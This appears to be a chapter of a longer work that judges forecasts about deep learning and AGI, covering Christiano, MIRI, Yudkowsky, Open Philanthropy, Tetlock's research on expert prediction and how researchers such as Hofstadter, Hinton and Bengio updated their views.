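An organisation's budget doesn't show how likely it thinks the case it works on is. A group that wants to do as much good as possible multiplies the probability of each case, p, by the value its work would have in that case, v. If it chooses case A over case B, it must think that p(A) × v(A) is larger than p(B) × v(B). It may still consider B far more likely, if work on A would be more valuable because fewer people are doing it or because progress is easier.

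In 2016 Paul Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later, when many more people would have worked on the problem. On that estimate, preparing for early AI is the better choice whenever its probability is above one in eleven. A group could therefore spend its whole budget preparing for early AI while being 90% sure that AI would come late.

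Each group therefore needs two scores. One is for its predictions, using the same verdicts as for anyone else. The other is for whether its research suited the systems that companies later built.

### Christiano's bet on prosaic AGI

In November 2016 Christiano published an essay about "prosaic" AGI, his term for a system that could replicate human behaviour but was built without fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence. Its builders would have better network designs, better training tricks and far more computing power than people had in 2016. This definition is close to the same-paradigm reading.

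Christiano called prosaic AGI "conceivable" and gave it a probability of more than 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and he thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with enough data and computation could do surprisingly well compared with methods that required understanding how to think. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years (2026 to 2036).

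Most of the essay explains why the case deserved work even if it was unlikely. Researchers could start immediately, because they could already write code that might become a very capable system with enough computing power. The details they didn't know, such as the network design, hardly affected the alignment proposals of the time. Christiano calculated that even if the right approach depended entirely on one such detail, knowing it in advance would speed up the work by at most a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely option. If one design had a 25% chance of being right, researchers could assume that design and expect to make at least a quarter of the progress they would make if they knew the right one.

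He also expected much of the work to remain useful even if AGI needed a new idea, since its builders would probably still use many of the same techniques. If alignment turned out to be impossible for prosaic systems, he thought people should find that out early, while they could still agree to build something else.

Calling this outcome "conceivable" was safe, but the prediction earns some credit because Marcus and Hassabis, among others, denied that deep learning would be enough. The prediction is unresolved, but there is evidence for it. Every leading system of 2026 is still a trained neural network, and researchers can't explain in any detail how one produces its answers.

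The 10% figure is less impressive. It is a lower limit, so it can't be given a Brier score, but a forecast of exactly 10% would receive a penalty of 0.81 if the first AGI is prosaic. Other safety researchers were also cautious, even three years later. In a newsletter summarising a set of 2019 interviews, Rohin Shah reports having given a 30–40% chance that AGI would use "essentially current techniques", a phrase he admitted was very hard to define. Adam Gleave, another interviewee, gave only a 10–20% chance that AGI would come from small variations on existing methods with vastly more data and computing power.

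Gleave also proposed a better test, which is whether researchers of 2019 could understand a PhD thesis describing the first AGI without too much work. He gave this a 40–50% chance, and gave about 50% to something radically different. Today's systems would pass easily, as far as their designs are public. A reader from 2019 would already know about transformers, text prediction and reinforcement learning, and would mainly be surprised by how well they work together.

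Christiano was also partly right about the training method. He thought reinforcement learning was the most likely way to train a prosaic system beyond human level, because other methods would need new ideas to get there. Companies came to rely on it, but they apply it to models already pretrained on human text, a step he didn't discuss.

Christiano's research bet was very successful. By 2017 he had joined OpenAI and was working with colleagues there and at DeepMind on training systems from human judgements. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. One network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions became the reward for a second network that controlled the robot. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot a backflip. OpenAI later used the same method on written answers to train ChatGPT.

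That success shows that he chose a good project, but not that he thought the probability was high. By his own argument, he would have made the same choice if he had put it at 10%.

### MIRI's two agendas

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had been working on alignment for longer than almost anyone else. Its main programme from 2014 was "agent foundations", a mathematical study of reasoning and decision-making. One of its questions was how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove. MIRI designed the theory to apply to any kind of AGI, including one based on machine learning.

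MIRI kept its research general on purpose. In a 2016 question-and-answer session, *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, staff said they didn't know which kind of AI would be the foundation of the first AGI. Looking for ideas that would work for any kind was one way to cope with that, so we can infer very little from MIRI's funding of this work about which kind it expected to succeed.

In 2016 MIRI added a second research programme in case AGI came from deep learning, and announced that half of its team would work on it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed eight topics, including how to train a system to imitate people reliably and how to train one to help a person judge its work.

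Another topic was how a system can detect that its training examples don't settle a question. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a talk by team lead Jessica Taylor, gives the example of an image classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs and is then shown a wild cat. One method keeps several models that have all done well on past examples. If they disagree about a new picture by more than a fixed margin, the system asks a person. Taylor explained that this is provably reliable only for very simple models, and only if the correct model is among those the system considers. Neither condition holds for a large neural network in the real world.

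Half of MIRI's staff moved to machine learning, but Taylor's talk doesn't support reading that split as even odds on deep learning. The machine learning agenda assumed that future systems would rely heavily on something like deep learning and that AGI would probably come within a couple of decades. Taylor was "not confident" that all its assumptions were true, but found them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. A footnote adds that someone who expected AGI to look quite different could still work on the agenda, because the machine learning parts were easier to study. A reply in the discussion of *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* describes the agenda as planning for a "relatively pessimistic scenario", with little time left and systems no more principled than current deep learning.

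### The 2017 updates point in opposite directions

What happened next shows why staff numbers shouldn't be read as probabilities. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now expected AGI sooner. One reason was that AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough, which suggested that other abilities might need fewer breakthroughs too. Researchers gave AGI before 2035 a "moderately higher probability" than a year or two earlier, although MIRI's combined estimate still made it fairly likely that AGI wouldn't arrive by then. They also put more weight on the possibility that AGI would resemble existing machine learning.

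That same year, MIRI cut back its machine learning programme. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) describes the work as "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The staff doing this work left on good terms for other projects, and their departure was the main reason MIRI spent less than planned. MIRI's stated probabilities had moved in favour of deep learning, so it would be wrong to infer from the staff list alone that MIRI had lost faith in it.

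MIRI's own scores support its explanation. Each year it rated its progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable") and compared the rating with its prediction. It classed most of the machine learning work under two headings, error tolerance and value specification. For 2016 it had predicted a 3 in both but gave itself a 1 and a 2. It gave itself a 5 in logical uncertainty, which was part of the older theoretical programme. The machine learning team had worked for only part of that year, so the low scores were an early judgement of how difficult the research was.

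MIRI cut the programme that better matched the systems that were later built. Language models learn by imitating human text, and companies now have to judge work that is hard for people to check, so at least two of the programme's eight topics became practical problems. It is much less clear whether a handful of mathematicians could have made progress on them in 2017, before anyone had a capable language model to study.

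### An alternative to gradient descent

MIRI's new project was far more ambitious. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". He wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks. The alternative would be as broadly useful but transparent from the start, so that its makers could understand what the finished system was doing. MIRI kept most of the details secret. It wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and hired Edward Kmett, one of the best-known Haskell developers.

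Soares worried that people could build intelligence without understanding it. Evolution had produced human brains without understanding anything, and researchers might likewise reach AGI "via huge amounts of gradient descent". So MIRI wasn't betting that deep learning would fail. It wanted an alternative because it thought a system made by gradient descent would be too opaque to align. Soares also said that MIRI's methods weren't meant to compete with machine learning on speed or efficiency, and wouldn't be classifying images any time soon.

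The project therefore needed the new foundations to work and to be ready before somebody reached AGI by the ordinary method. Spending grew from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to over $7.4 million in 2020, though the 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff during the pandemic.

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a mistake in the theory. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work, partly because it was going too slowly given how soon they thought AGI might come. GPT-3 had come out seven months earlier, but the update doesn't mention it.

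MIRI's bet failed, but its published expectations about method did not. In 2018 Soares took seriously the possibility that gradient descent would lead to AGI. That question is still open, with evidence in favour. Like Christiano, he claimed only that it was possible, so the credit is modest. MIRI's view that AGI might well not arrive by 2035 can't be settled yet, and MIRI put no number on it. In 2017 MIRI shifted towards earlier dates, which was the right direction.

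In January 2024, MIRI wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been "more impressive than some of us expected", which made it more plausible to some staff that AGI would need few or no further algorithmic advances. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate of the time to AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6; one person estimated 52 years. By then MIRI was giving policy and public communication priority over research.

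### What Yudkowsky expected from deep learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, did more than almost anyone else to make people worry about advanced AI. People disagree about whether he dismissed neural networks, partly because they mix strong and weak evidence.

Yudkowsky's dated texts are the best evidence. In 2008 he complained that people were still marketing neural networks as a revolutionary idea after 30 years of failing to produce real AI, but added that this failure didn't by itself justify any particular conclusion. When DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first victory over a professional in January 2016, he called it a sign that the remaining time might be short. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong thread *How big a deal is this?*, he wrote that AlphaGo's success did not show that "deep learning in particular is going to be the Game Over algorithm", but that it suggested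 human intelligence was "not that complicated" and current algorithms had reached some of its foundations.

He also said the next such sign might be a sudden jump in machines' ability to write programs. Large language models have since made that jump. He didn't predict when it would happen or what method would produce it, so this was more a good choice of indicator than a successful forecast.

Yudkowsky wrote much of the reference site Arbital. Its undated page *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* considers, as one of several possible scenarios, a powerful AI made by running "algorithms akin to deep learning" on Google's or Amazon's computers. Together with the 2016 agenda he co-authored, the page shows that he took AGI from something like deep learning seriously. None of these texts says how likely he thought it was, so they can't be scored as forecasts about method.

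The second kind of evidence is a remembered remark. A forum user recalls that Yudkowsky wrote in a Facebook group that deep learning was not the royal road to AGI, and that he leaned towards symbolic AI. In one account, the date is between 2014 and 2017 and the part about symbolic AI is hazy. In another, it is 2015 or 2016, and he "specifically" said that deep learning wasn't the royal road. Another user asked for the post, but nobody seems to have found it. The remark isn't implausible, since it resembles the more careful sentence about AlphaGo, but it counts as unsupported without a text from the time.

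The third kind is Yudkowsky's own admission. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he used to say stacking more layers of transformers wouldn't lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought that approach would. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes.

This is also a recollection, but it is more believable than most because hindsight bias would have pushed him the other way. He can't have said it about transformers before June 2017, when the design was published, so it doesn't confirm the Facebook remark. He also admitted less than many people assume, which was only that he had wrongly expected bigger transformers to stop improving before they reached GPT-4's level. His claim that more layers alone wouldn't reach AGI is still open, and the evidence has favoured it since companies added large-scale reinforcement learning in 2024.

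### Opacity or timing

Gwern, who published an essay on scaling in 2020, has defended Yudkowsky's record. Gwern says Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work. His main objection was that they are inscrutable, which would make it extremely hard to trust one with great power. In Gwern's view, Yudkowsky was wrong about timing, as was nearly everyone who looked at neural networks in 2008, because the best ones could then do little more than recognise handwritten digits.

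The defence fits the documents well. Soares made the same objection to gradient descent in 2018, when MIRI had no need to explain away an embarrassing prediction. The defence also fits Yudkowsky's surprise at how far the method had already got with GPT-4.

A commenter who had long expected neural networks to succeed replied that this doesn't help much "if no other paradigms ever had a chance". That criticism of MIRI's research is hard to answer. A safer kind of AI protects nobody if it arrives decades after the dangerous kind. Being wrong about timing is also a serious error when choosing projects, because the time remaining determines which ones can finish. If MIRI had expected GPT-4 by 2023, it would probably not have spent 2017 to 2020 looking for a replacement for gradient descent.

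### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

The best-known attack on Yudkowsky's record is *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) by Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance. Garfinkel argued that people were giving Yudkowsky's confident predictions of doom too much weight, and listed old predictions of his that had turned out badly. Some of these concern risk, and three are about technology.

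In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology no later than 2010. In 2001 he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Both predictions were wrong. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with some deep new insights creating AGI in a basement. The AI would then improve itself by rewriting its own code.

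This last prediction is the most relevant to deep learning, because it is about what AGI would be made from. Yudkowsky expected ideas to matter most, while Hanson gave more importance to computing power and "content", roughly what people now call data. Yudkowsky argued, among other things, that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind can't be very complicated. Garfinkel replies that a short program can still need an enormous amount of computing power to produce anything intelligent. Deep learning has worked that way, since a transformer's code fits on a few pages but is useless without a very large training run. The basement prediction is open, with strong evidence against it.

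Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky's record. His list can therefore show that Yudkowsky made several bold errors, but not how often he was wrong.

One critic objected that the clearest failures were more than 20 years old and that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned his work from before 2003. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with cleaner records have often made fewer claims. He thought pioneers were most useful for showing which ideas to take seriously, even if their probability estimates deserved much less weight.

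Another reply was that deep learning had vindicated Yudkowsky's picture of AI, since a very simple general design, written in a few dozen lines of code, now solves problems in many fields. That is half right. He did expect a simple general method to beat many specialised ones, but the same reply lists enormous increases in computing power among the features of deep learning, and his picture of AI built in a basement did not allow for those. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a separate scoring of the 2008 debate, gives him a clear win over Hanson on Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered common-sense facts. Hanson had praised Cyc, while Yudkowsky had called most of it bogus.

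Commenting later under the post, Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. He said he should have explained that his examples were the ones that came to mind after he read old essays and mailing lists. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

Little evidence from 2016 to 2019 supports the criticism, though. Yudkowsky's statements about deep learning from those years are hedged, and the one error he admitted was expecting too little from it. Nothing in Garfinkel's list shows that Yudkowsky confidently predicted its failure.

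### Open Philanthropy's 10%

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the large American funder Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He drew partly on his colleague Luke Muehlhauser's study of past AI forecasts. He was moderately confident that the 10% would hold up under further study, but highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%.

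Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave more concrete ways for AI to qualify. One was being able to do, unaided and at a similar cost, the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. Another was being able to take over everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then causes a change of that size.

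Neither has happened as of December 2026. The best models still fall short of an ordinary employee on much office work, and robots can't do most physical jobs. Mathematics comes closest to meeting the criterion about scientists, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't a technology that transforms the economy. The forecast stays open until May 2036.

Even then it will be hard to score, because someone who privately thought 60% could also have said "at least 10%". If the 10% were spread evenly over the 20 years, about 5% would fall in the nine and a half years that remain. Few people who follow AI would now go that low, so the number looks too cautious, though a higher probability is still consistent with "at least 10%".

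Open Philanthropy's 10% forecast wasn't bold in 2016 either. In the same months, researchers answering Grace's survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2025, which was a harder target in less than half the time. Open Philanthropy stood out because it treated a 10% chance as a reason to spend money.

Open Philanthropy's grants show no clear view about research methods. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $1.25 million in 2017, when MIRI was turning to alternatives to gradient descent. In 2017 it also promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was betting on deep learning. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit of the OpenAI grant to come from the partnership, including a board seat for Karnofsky, so the grant's size is weak evidence that it favoured deep learning.

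## Judging whether someone changed their mind

When an interviewer asked Yudkowsky whether his intuition about transformers had been wrong, he said yes. Few others in this debate have admitted a mistake as plainly. How people react to surprising results matters as much as their original forecasts. Someone who was wrong in 2018 and corrected the mistake two years later may be a better guide today than someone who happened to be right. In "Quantifying the Unquantifiable", the first chapter of *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock says good judges should both "get it right" and "think the right way", and that the second includes changing their beliefs in response to evidence (Tetlock, 2005).

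### A test for an update

A statement counts as an update if the person making it names the earlier belief, says what evidence changed it, speaks reasonably soon after that evidence appeared, and afterwards forecasts or behaves differently.

The first condition guards against hindsight bias. The second and third help distinguish learning from following fashion. A researcher who changed their mind about language models in 2020 was probably reacting to GPT-3, while one who did so in 2024 may only have been reacting to other researchers. The fourth matters because it is easy to say "I was wrong" and then go on as before.

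Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, met all four conditions with numerical forecasts. In mid-2021 he ran a contest to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a set of problems from American high-school competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them. According to a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters expected 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. The actual figure was 50%. He then published new forecasts for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range, and the result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at the 66th. Both were near the middle of what he expected, though two results can't prove good calibration.

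### When holding firm is right

People who keep their opinion after a surprising result aren't necessarily stubborn. Suppose a researcher in 2019 gives a 30% probability to the view that trained networks will be enough for AGI, and 70% to the view that AGI needs some further ingredient. Then GPT-3 comes out and writes fluent text. By Bayes' theorem, the researcher's new odds are the old odds, 30 to 70, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first view divided by its probability under the second.

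If the researcher thought bigger networks would become fluent whether or not they led to AGI, the researcher's estimate of the chance of fluent text might have been 80% in both cases. The ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so the odds don't change and the researcher should stay at 30%. LeCun was roughly in this position, because he had already predicted great success for learning from unlabelled data.

Suppose another researcher also starts at 30%, but has argued that a network without built-in grammar could hardly ever write a coherent page. Fluent text then had perhaps a 10% chance under this researcher's version of the second view, compared with 90% under the first. The ratio is 9, so the odds become 270 to 70 and the probability rises to 79%, which means this researcher would be wrong to carry on as before.

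The calculation is fair only if it uses the probabilities the person would have given beforehand, because people can easily decide afterwards that their theory always allowed for fluent text. The ratio also requires an estimate of how likely the event would be if the person's understanding was wrong. Collins's book review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that few of Tetlock's experts considered this spontaneously.

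Small amounts of evidence also add up. If a result has a 90% chance under the first view and a 70% chance under the second, it should raise the researcher's confidence in the first view only from 30% to 36%. Five such independent results should raise it to 60%. A critic can therefore reasonably treat each new model as weak evidence and still, after several years, hold a view far from the one the evidence supports.

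### How Tetlock's experts defended failed forecasts

Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about 20 years, until 2003. He typically gave them three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and asked them to divide ten points of probability among the three. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives a total of about 29,000 predictions. *The Guessing Game*, a WNYC Studios radio interview with Tetlock, gives more than 82,000, probably because it counts each of the three probabilities separately.

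The experts barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, and worse than a simple rule that recent trends would continue. Tetlock also sorted them by how they thought. "Hedgehogs" explained most things with one big idea, while "foxes" drew on many smaller ones and tolerated contradictions. The foxes forecast better and learned more from failure. LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, that after a wrong forecast foxes changed their views by 59% of the amount Bayes' theorem required, and hedgehogs by 19%. In the example above, where the probability should rise from 30% to 79%, a typical fox would reach 59% and a typical hedgehog 39%. After a correct forecast, hedgehogs moved by 80% of the required amount.

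When Tetlock asked the experts about their failed forecasts, they used seven kinds of defence. Some said that the forecast's conditions had not been met, that it had almost come true, or that it would come true later. Others blamed an unlikely outside shock, bad luck or the impossibility of predicting such things. Some said they had made the right mistake, as supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq did when they argued it was safer to overestimate Saddam Hussein's weapons than to underestimate them.

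Any of these defences can be true. Tetlock's best evidence that the experts were making excuses is that they didn't apply the same defences to other people's forecasts. Collins notes that they often said their own forecasts had nearly come true, but almost nobody said this of a rival's. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses, and LeCompte reports that the hedgehogs matched the foxes only when the credit was implausibly large.

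Tetlock kept his experts anonymous because wary professionals would not take part without that promise. The people who argued about deep learning used their own names and often had companies, grants or reputations at stake, so they had more reason to defend themselves.

### The same defences in the AI debate

Pearl had a good case that the condition of his claim was not met. His argument was about systems that only observe the world, and language models learn from people who have already done the experiments. This defence is legitimate when the condition was part of the original claim, as it was in Pearl's mathematics, and other people can check whether it held. The defence doesn't apply to his broader dismissal of deep learning as curve fitting.

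Hinton used the timing defence about radiologists when he said he had been wrong about the date but not the direction. This defence is fair when the date was incidental to the claim, or when the person gives a new date that could also prove wrong. Training a radiologist takes about a decade, so Hinton's advice to stop training them depended entirely on the date.

Brooks came close to saying "almost right" when he counted an *Economist* headline about AI's limitations as a story that the era of deep learning was over. But Brundage marked himself wrong when his StarCraft tournament forecast missed by one place. A near miss is worth reporting if the scorer can measure how near it was and gives rivals the same allowance, but it shouldn't change the score.

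It is hard to tell from a single forecast whether someone was wrong or just unlucky. Gwern raises this question about people who ignored neural networks, and it has no clear answer unless the same people made many other forecasts.

The right-mistake defence is legitimate if the person explained the stakes in advance. Christiano did so in 2016, when he argued that preparing for deep learning made sense even if it probably wouldn't lead to AGI. If the field had stalled, he could have pointed to that argument without having to invent a justification afterwards.

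### Hofstadter's reversal

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, became famous for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about minds and self-reference. In January 2018 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "The Shallowness of Google Translate". He tested the program on a sentence about a couple who own two of everything, including his car and her car. French uses the same word for "his" and "her" in front of "car", so a translator has to find another way to show who owns which. Google's program, which already ran on a deep network, didn't do this, and its translation lost the distinction between his and hers.

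Hofstadter concluded that the program handled words without understanding them. He saw no reason in principle why machines couldn't one day translate novels and jokes, but thought this would happen only when they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people are, which he believed was still extremely far away. In June 2022 he was no more impressed by GPT-3. He reported in *The Economist* that GPT-3 had given a time when asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel.

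A year later Hofstadter had changed his mind. In *Doug Hofstadter* (Kim, 2023), an episode of the podcast Getting2Alpha, he said he used to think nothing would come close to a human mind for hundreds of years. He had learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and making such rigid machines behave flexibly had seemed almost infinitely far off. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov and the success of the Go programs had begun to undermine this belief, and systems that translated well, answered difficult questions and wrote poetry later weakened it further. Asked how soon AI might overtake people, he said that part of him thought five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

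He also admitted a mistake about how such systems could work, which is rarer. Signals in a language model's network travel in one direction only, from the first layer to the last, and Hofstadter had never imagined that anything deep could come from that. (The model does read its own earlier words before it writes the next one, so the process as a whole involves some feedback.)

Hofstadter's change was less sudden than it looks. Gwern's *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* says that Hofstadter had been expressing such fears in private since at least 2014. He hints at them at the end of the *Atlantic* essay, where he says he fervently hopes thinking machines are far off. So he had given the public a more comfortable version of his views than he gave his colleagues, and the change in 2023 was partly that he stopped doing so.

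Soon after the podcast, Hofstadter published a warning against treating chatbots as reliable authorities when they know the world only through text (quoted in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth*, 2023). He had changed his mind about how fast the systems were improving, but he still didn't trust them.

### Aaronson and the thousand-year guess

Scott Aaronson's 2009 position was barely a forecast. He told Yudkowsky on a podcast that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that it might plausibly take thousands of years. He said his uncertainty was "in the exponent", meaning that he didn't even know how many digits the number of years would have. In December 2023, he wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that he had been wrong not to take seriously the possibility that AI would transform civilisation within the next decade or so.

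He changed his mind during the pandemic, when he saw what generative models could do. He then spent about two years at OpenAI studying what theoretical computer science could contribute to AI safety. This was a quick change by academic standards, and it affected what he did more than revising an estimate would have.

Aaronson also defends his younger self. He points out that Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, and nobody did. Most experts also failed to predict the rise of neural networks, and Aaronson still knows of no principle that would have predicted it. In 2014 it had occurred to him that training a chatbot on all the text on the internet should work far better than existing methods, but he assumed the experts had a good reason for not trying it.

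This is Tetlock's unpredictability defence, and Aaronson himself explains why it isn't enough. He had demanded proof from people who expected dramatic change, but not from people who expected things to stay the same, so in practice his professed ignorance amounted to a prediction that little would happen. If he had taken "uncertainty in the exponent" literally and spread his probability equally across 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000, he would have given human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance within a century.

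Some readers who replied to Aaronson also made admissions. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, wrote that the theory of 2010 had implied such progress was impossible with any method in sight. He concluded that the field had greatly overestimated both its understanding of learning and the complexity of human intelligence. Ernie Davis, presumably the computer scientist who wrote a book with Marcus in 2019, said that in 2010, 2016 and 2019 he had not foreseen the boom.

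Mark Srednicki did not change his mind. He had seen nothing to suggest that even human-level AI was close but, unlike most people who hold firm, he named a sign that would be easy to check. An AI would have to find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, one that avoids complex analysis, from the basic facts the proof requires. Perhaps nobody has run exactly that test, but AI has since proved much harder theorems, so by his own standard he now has a strong reason to reconsider.

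### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

In May 2023 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had once thought it would take 30 to 50 years or longer for AI to become smarter than people, but that he no longer thought so. A few days later he gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He had just left Google so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI.

Hinton's view shifted partly because Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and partly because he compared digital computers with the brain. He had been trying to design low-power computers that learn more as brains do, and he came to think that ordinary digital computers had a decisive advantage. Many copies of one network can learn from different data and then combine the changes to their weights, whereas people can share what they know only slowly, by methods such as talking. He also noticed that GPT-4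 held far more knowledge than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. Backpropagation might therefore be a better way of learning than whatever the brain uses.

Hinton stopped assuming that the brain's way of learning must be better than backpropagation, which was a larger change than the new date. In 2017 he wanted to throw backpropagation away, and as late as December 2022 he presented a possible replacement, the forward-forward algorithm. He still believes that the brain learns in some other way.

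Bengio told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he and many others had been surprised by the "giant leap" in systems such as ChatGPT. He said that researchers who used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, including him, now thought it might take a few years to a couple of decades. His own estimate that year was 5 to 20 years. He told WNYC Studios that this surprise was why he signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He has since turned his research towards safety, led an international scientific report on AI risks and, in 2025, founded LawZero, a nonprofit to develop safer kinds of AI.

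But Bengio didn't change his mind about method. In the same month as the open letter, he argued in a co-written essay that large models still needed a better way to reason. The two positions are compatible, since a researcher can think something is missing and also expect somebody to find it soon. OpenAI released its first reasoning model 18 months later.

Hofstadter, Hinton and Bengio all estimated roughly 5 to 20 years within a few months of one another, but their estimates weren't independent. Hinton and Bengio have been close colleagues for decades, and Hofstadter brought up an interview with Hinton during the podcast. None of the ranges can be proven wrong before 2043, and all of them would be consistent with a widely accepted AGI in 2028.

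### OpenAI and Google change direction

Organisations rarely announce that they were wrong, so the evidence is mostly in what they start and stop doing. In June 2016, OpenAI's published goals included a household robot, a single agent that could play many games, and an agent with a useful understanding of language. The games project ended in 2019 with a victory at Dota 2. The robotics team taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube the same year, and OpenAI later closed the team.

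Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who had led the robotics project, explained in a 2021 podcast why it had ended. The team had thought it could go very far with reinforcement learning and data that its own systems generated. He now believed that pretraining made a model more capable for about a hundredth of the cost, and that robotics had too little data. He added that OpenAI would probably have continued if it had been a robotics company. His statement meets the test for an update about as well as any individual's does, since he named the old belief, his reason for dropping it and the project that ended as a result.

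Commercial pressure can't explain how the shift began, because GPT-1 and GPT-2 came out in 2018 and early 2019, and OpenAI had no product to sell until June 2020. Money soon became important, partly because OpenAI had come to believe that bigger models were better, and building them would take far more computing power than donations could buy. In March 2019, a month after GPT-2, it set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. By the time the robotics team closed, both this belief and the need for money favoured language models, and we can't tell from Zaremba's account how much each counted.

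Google's case looks quite different. In April 2023 it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Hassabis. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that a single team backed by Google's computing power would make faster progress. The team's first big project was the Gemini models. ChatGPT had come out five months before the merger. In February, a factual error in an advertisement for Google's rival chatbot had contributed to a one-day drop of about $100 billion in the company's market value.

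The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind is poor evidence that anyone at Google had changed their mind about language models. Researchers at Google Brain had invented the transformer, and both laboratories had trained models larger than GPT-3 before ChatGPT existed. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters in 2021, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion in 2022. DeepMind had also spent years seeking more independence from Google, so a scientific discovery probably wasn't the reason its leaders accepted the merger. The most likely change is that Google wanted a product more urgently.

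People at DeepMind may still have changed their minds, but earlier and more quietly. In 2021 several of its leading researchers argued in *Reward is enough* that an agent could acquire general intelligence by learning to maximise a reward. DeepMind's main product is now a model that learns first from human text. The company does not seem to have said publicly that the older view was wrong, and some of its researchers would deny that it was.

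### How the cases compare

In the table, a reinterpretation is a new reading of an old claim that makes it fit later events. A silent change is a new position or action with no mention of the old one. Some people appear twice because they treated different beliefs differently. Silent changes are certainly more common than the table shows, since a person who quietly stops making a claim leaves no text to find.

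| Case | Class | What happened to the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter, on timing | Explicit admission | From hundreds of years to perhaps 5 to 20 |
| Aaronson, on timing | Explicit admission | Gave up treating ignorance as a reason to expect no change |
| Hinton, on timing and backpropagation | Explicit admission | Came to think digital networks may learn better than brains |
| Hinton, on radiologists | Reinterpretation | Said he had meant only image analysis, but admitted the date was wrong |
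| Bengio, on timing | Explicit admission | From decades or centuries to 5 to 20 years |
| Bengio, on missing ideas | Unchanged with reasons | Still wanted better reasoning in 2023 |
| Yudkowsky, on bigger transformers | Explicit admission | Agreed that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected |
| MIRI, on replacing gradient descent | Explicit admission | Said in 2020 that the project had largely failed |
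| Pearl, on causation | Explicit admission | Accepted that text gives models a way around his limit |
| Chollet, on o3 | Explicit admission | Called it a breakthrough, but credited a form of search |
| Zaremba, on OpenAI's robotics | Explicit admission | Came to prefer pretraining to self-generated data |
| Marcus, on scale alone | Unchanged with reasons | Still says that scaling is not enough |
| Marcus, on hybrids | Reinterpretation | Counts the ordinary code in Claude Code as symbolic AI |
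| Brooks, on the "next big thing" | Reinterpretation | Counts language models as something beyond deep learning |
| LeCun, on world models | Unchanged with reasons | Says that language models can't predict the results of actions |
| Sutton, on learning from experience | Unchanged with reasons | Says that language models only imitate people |
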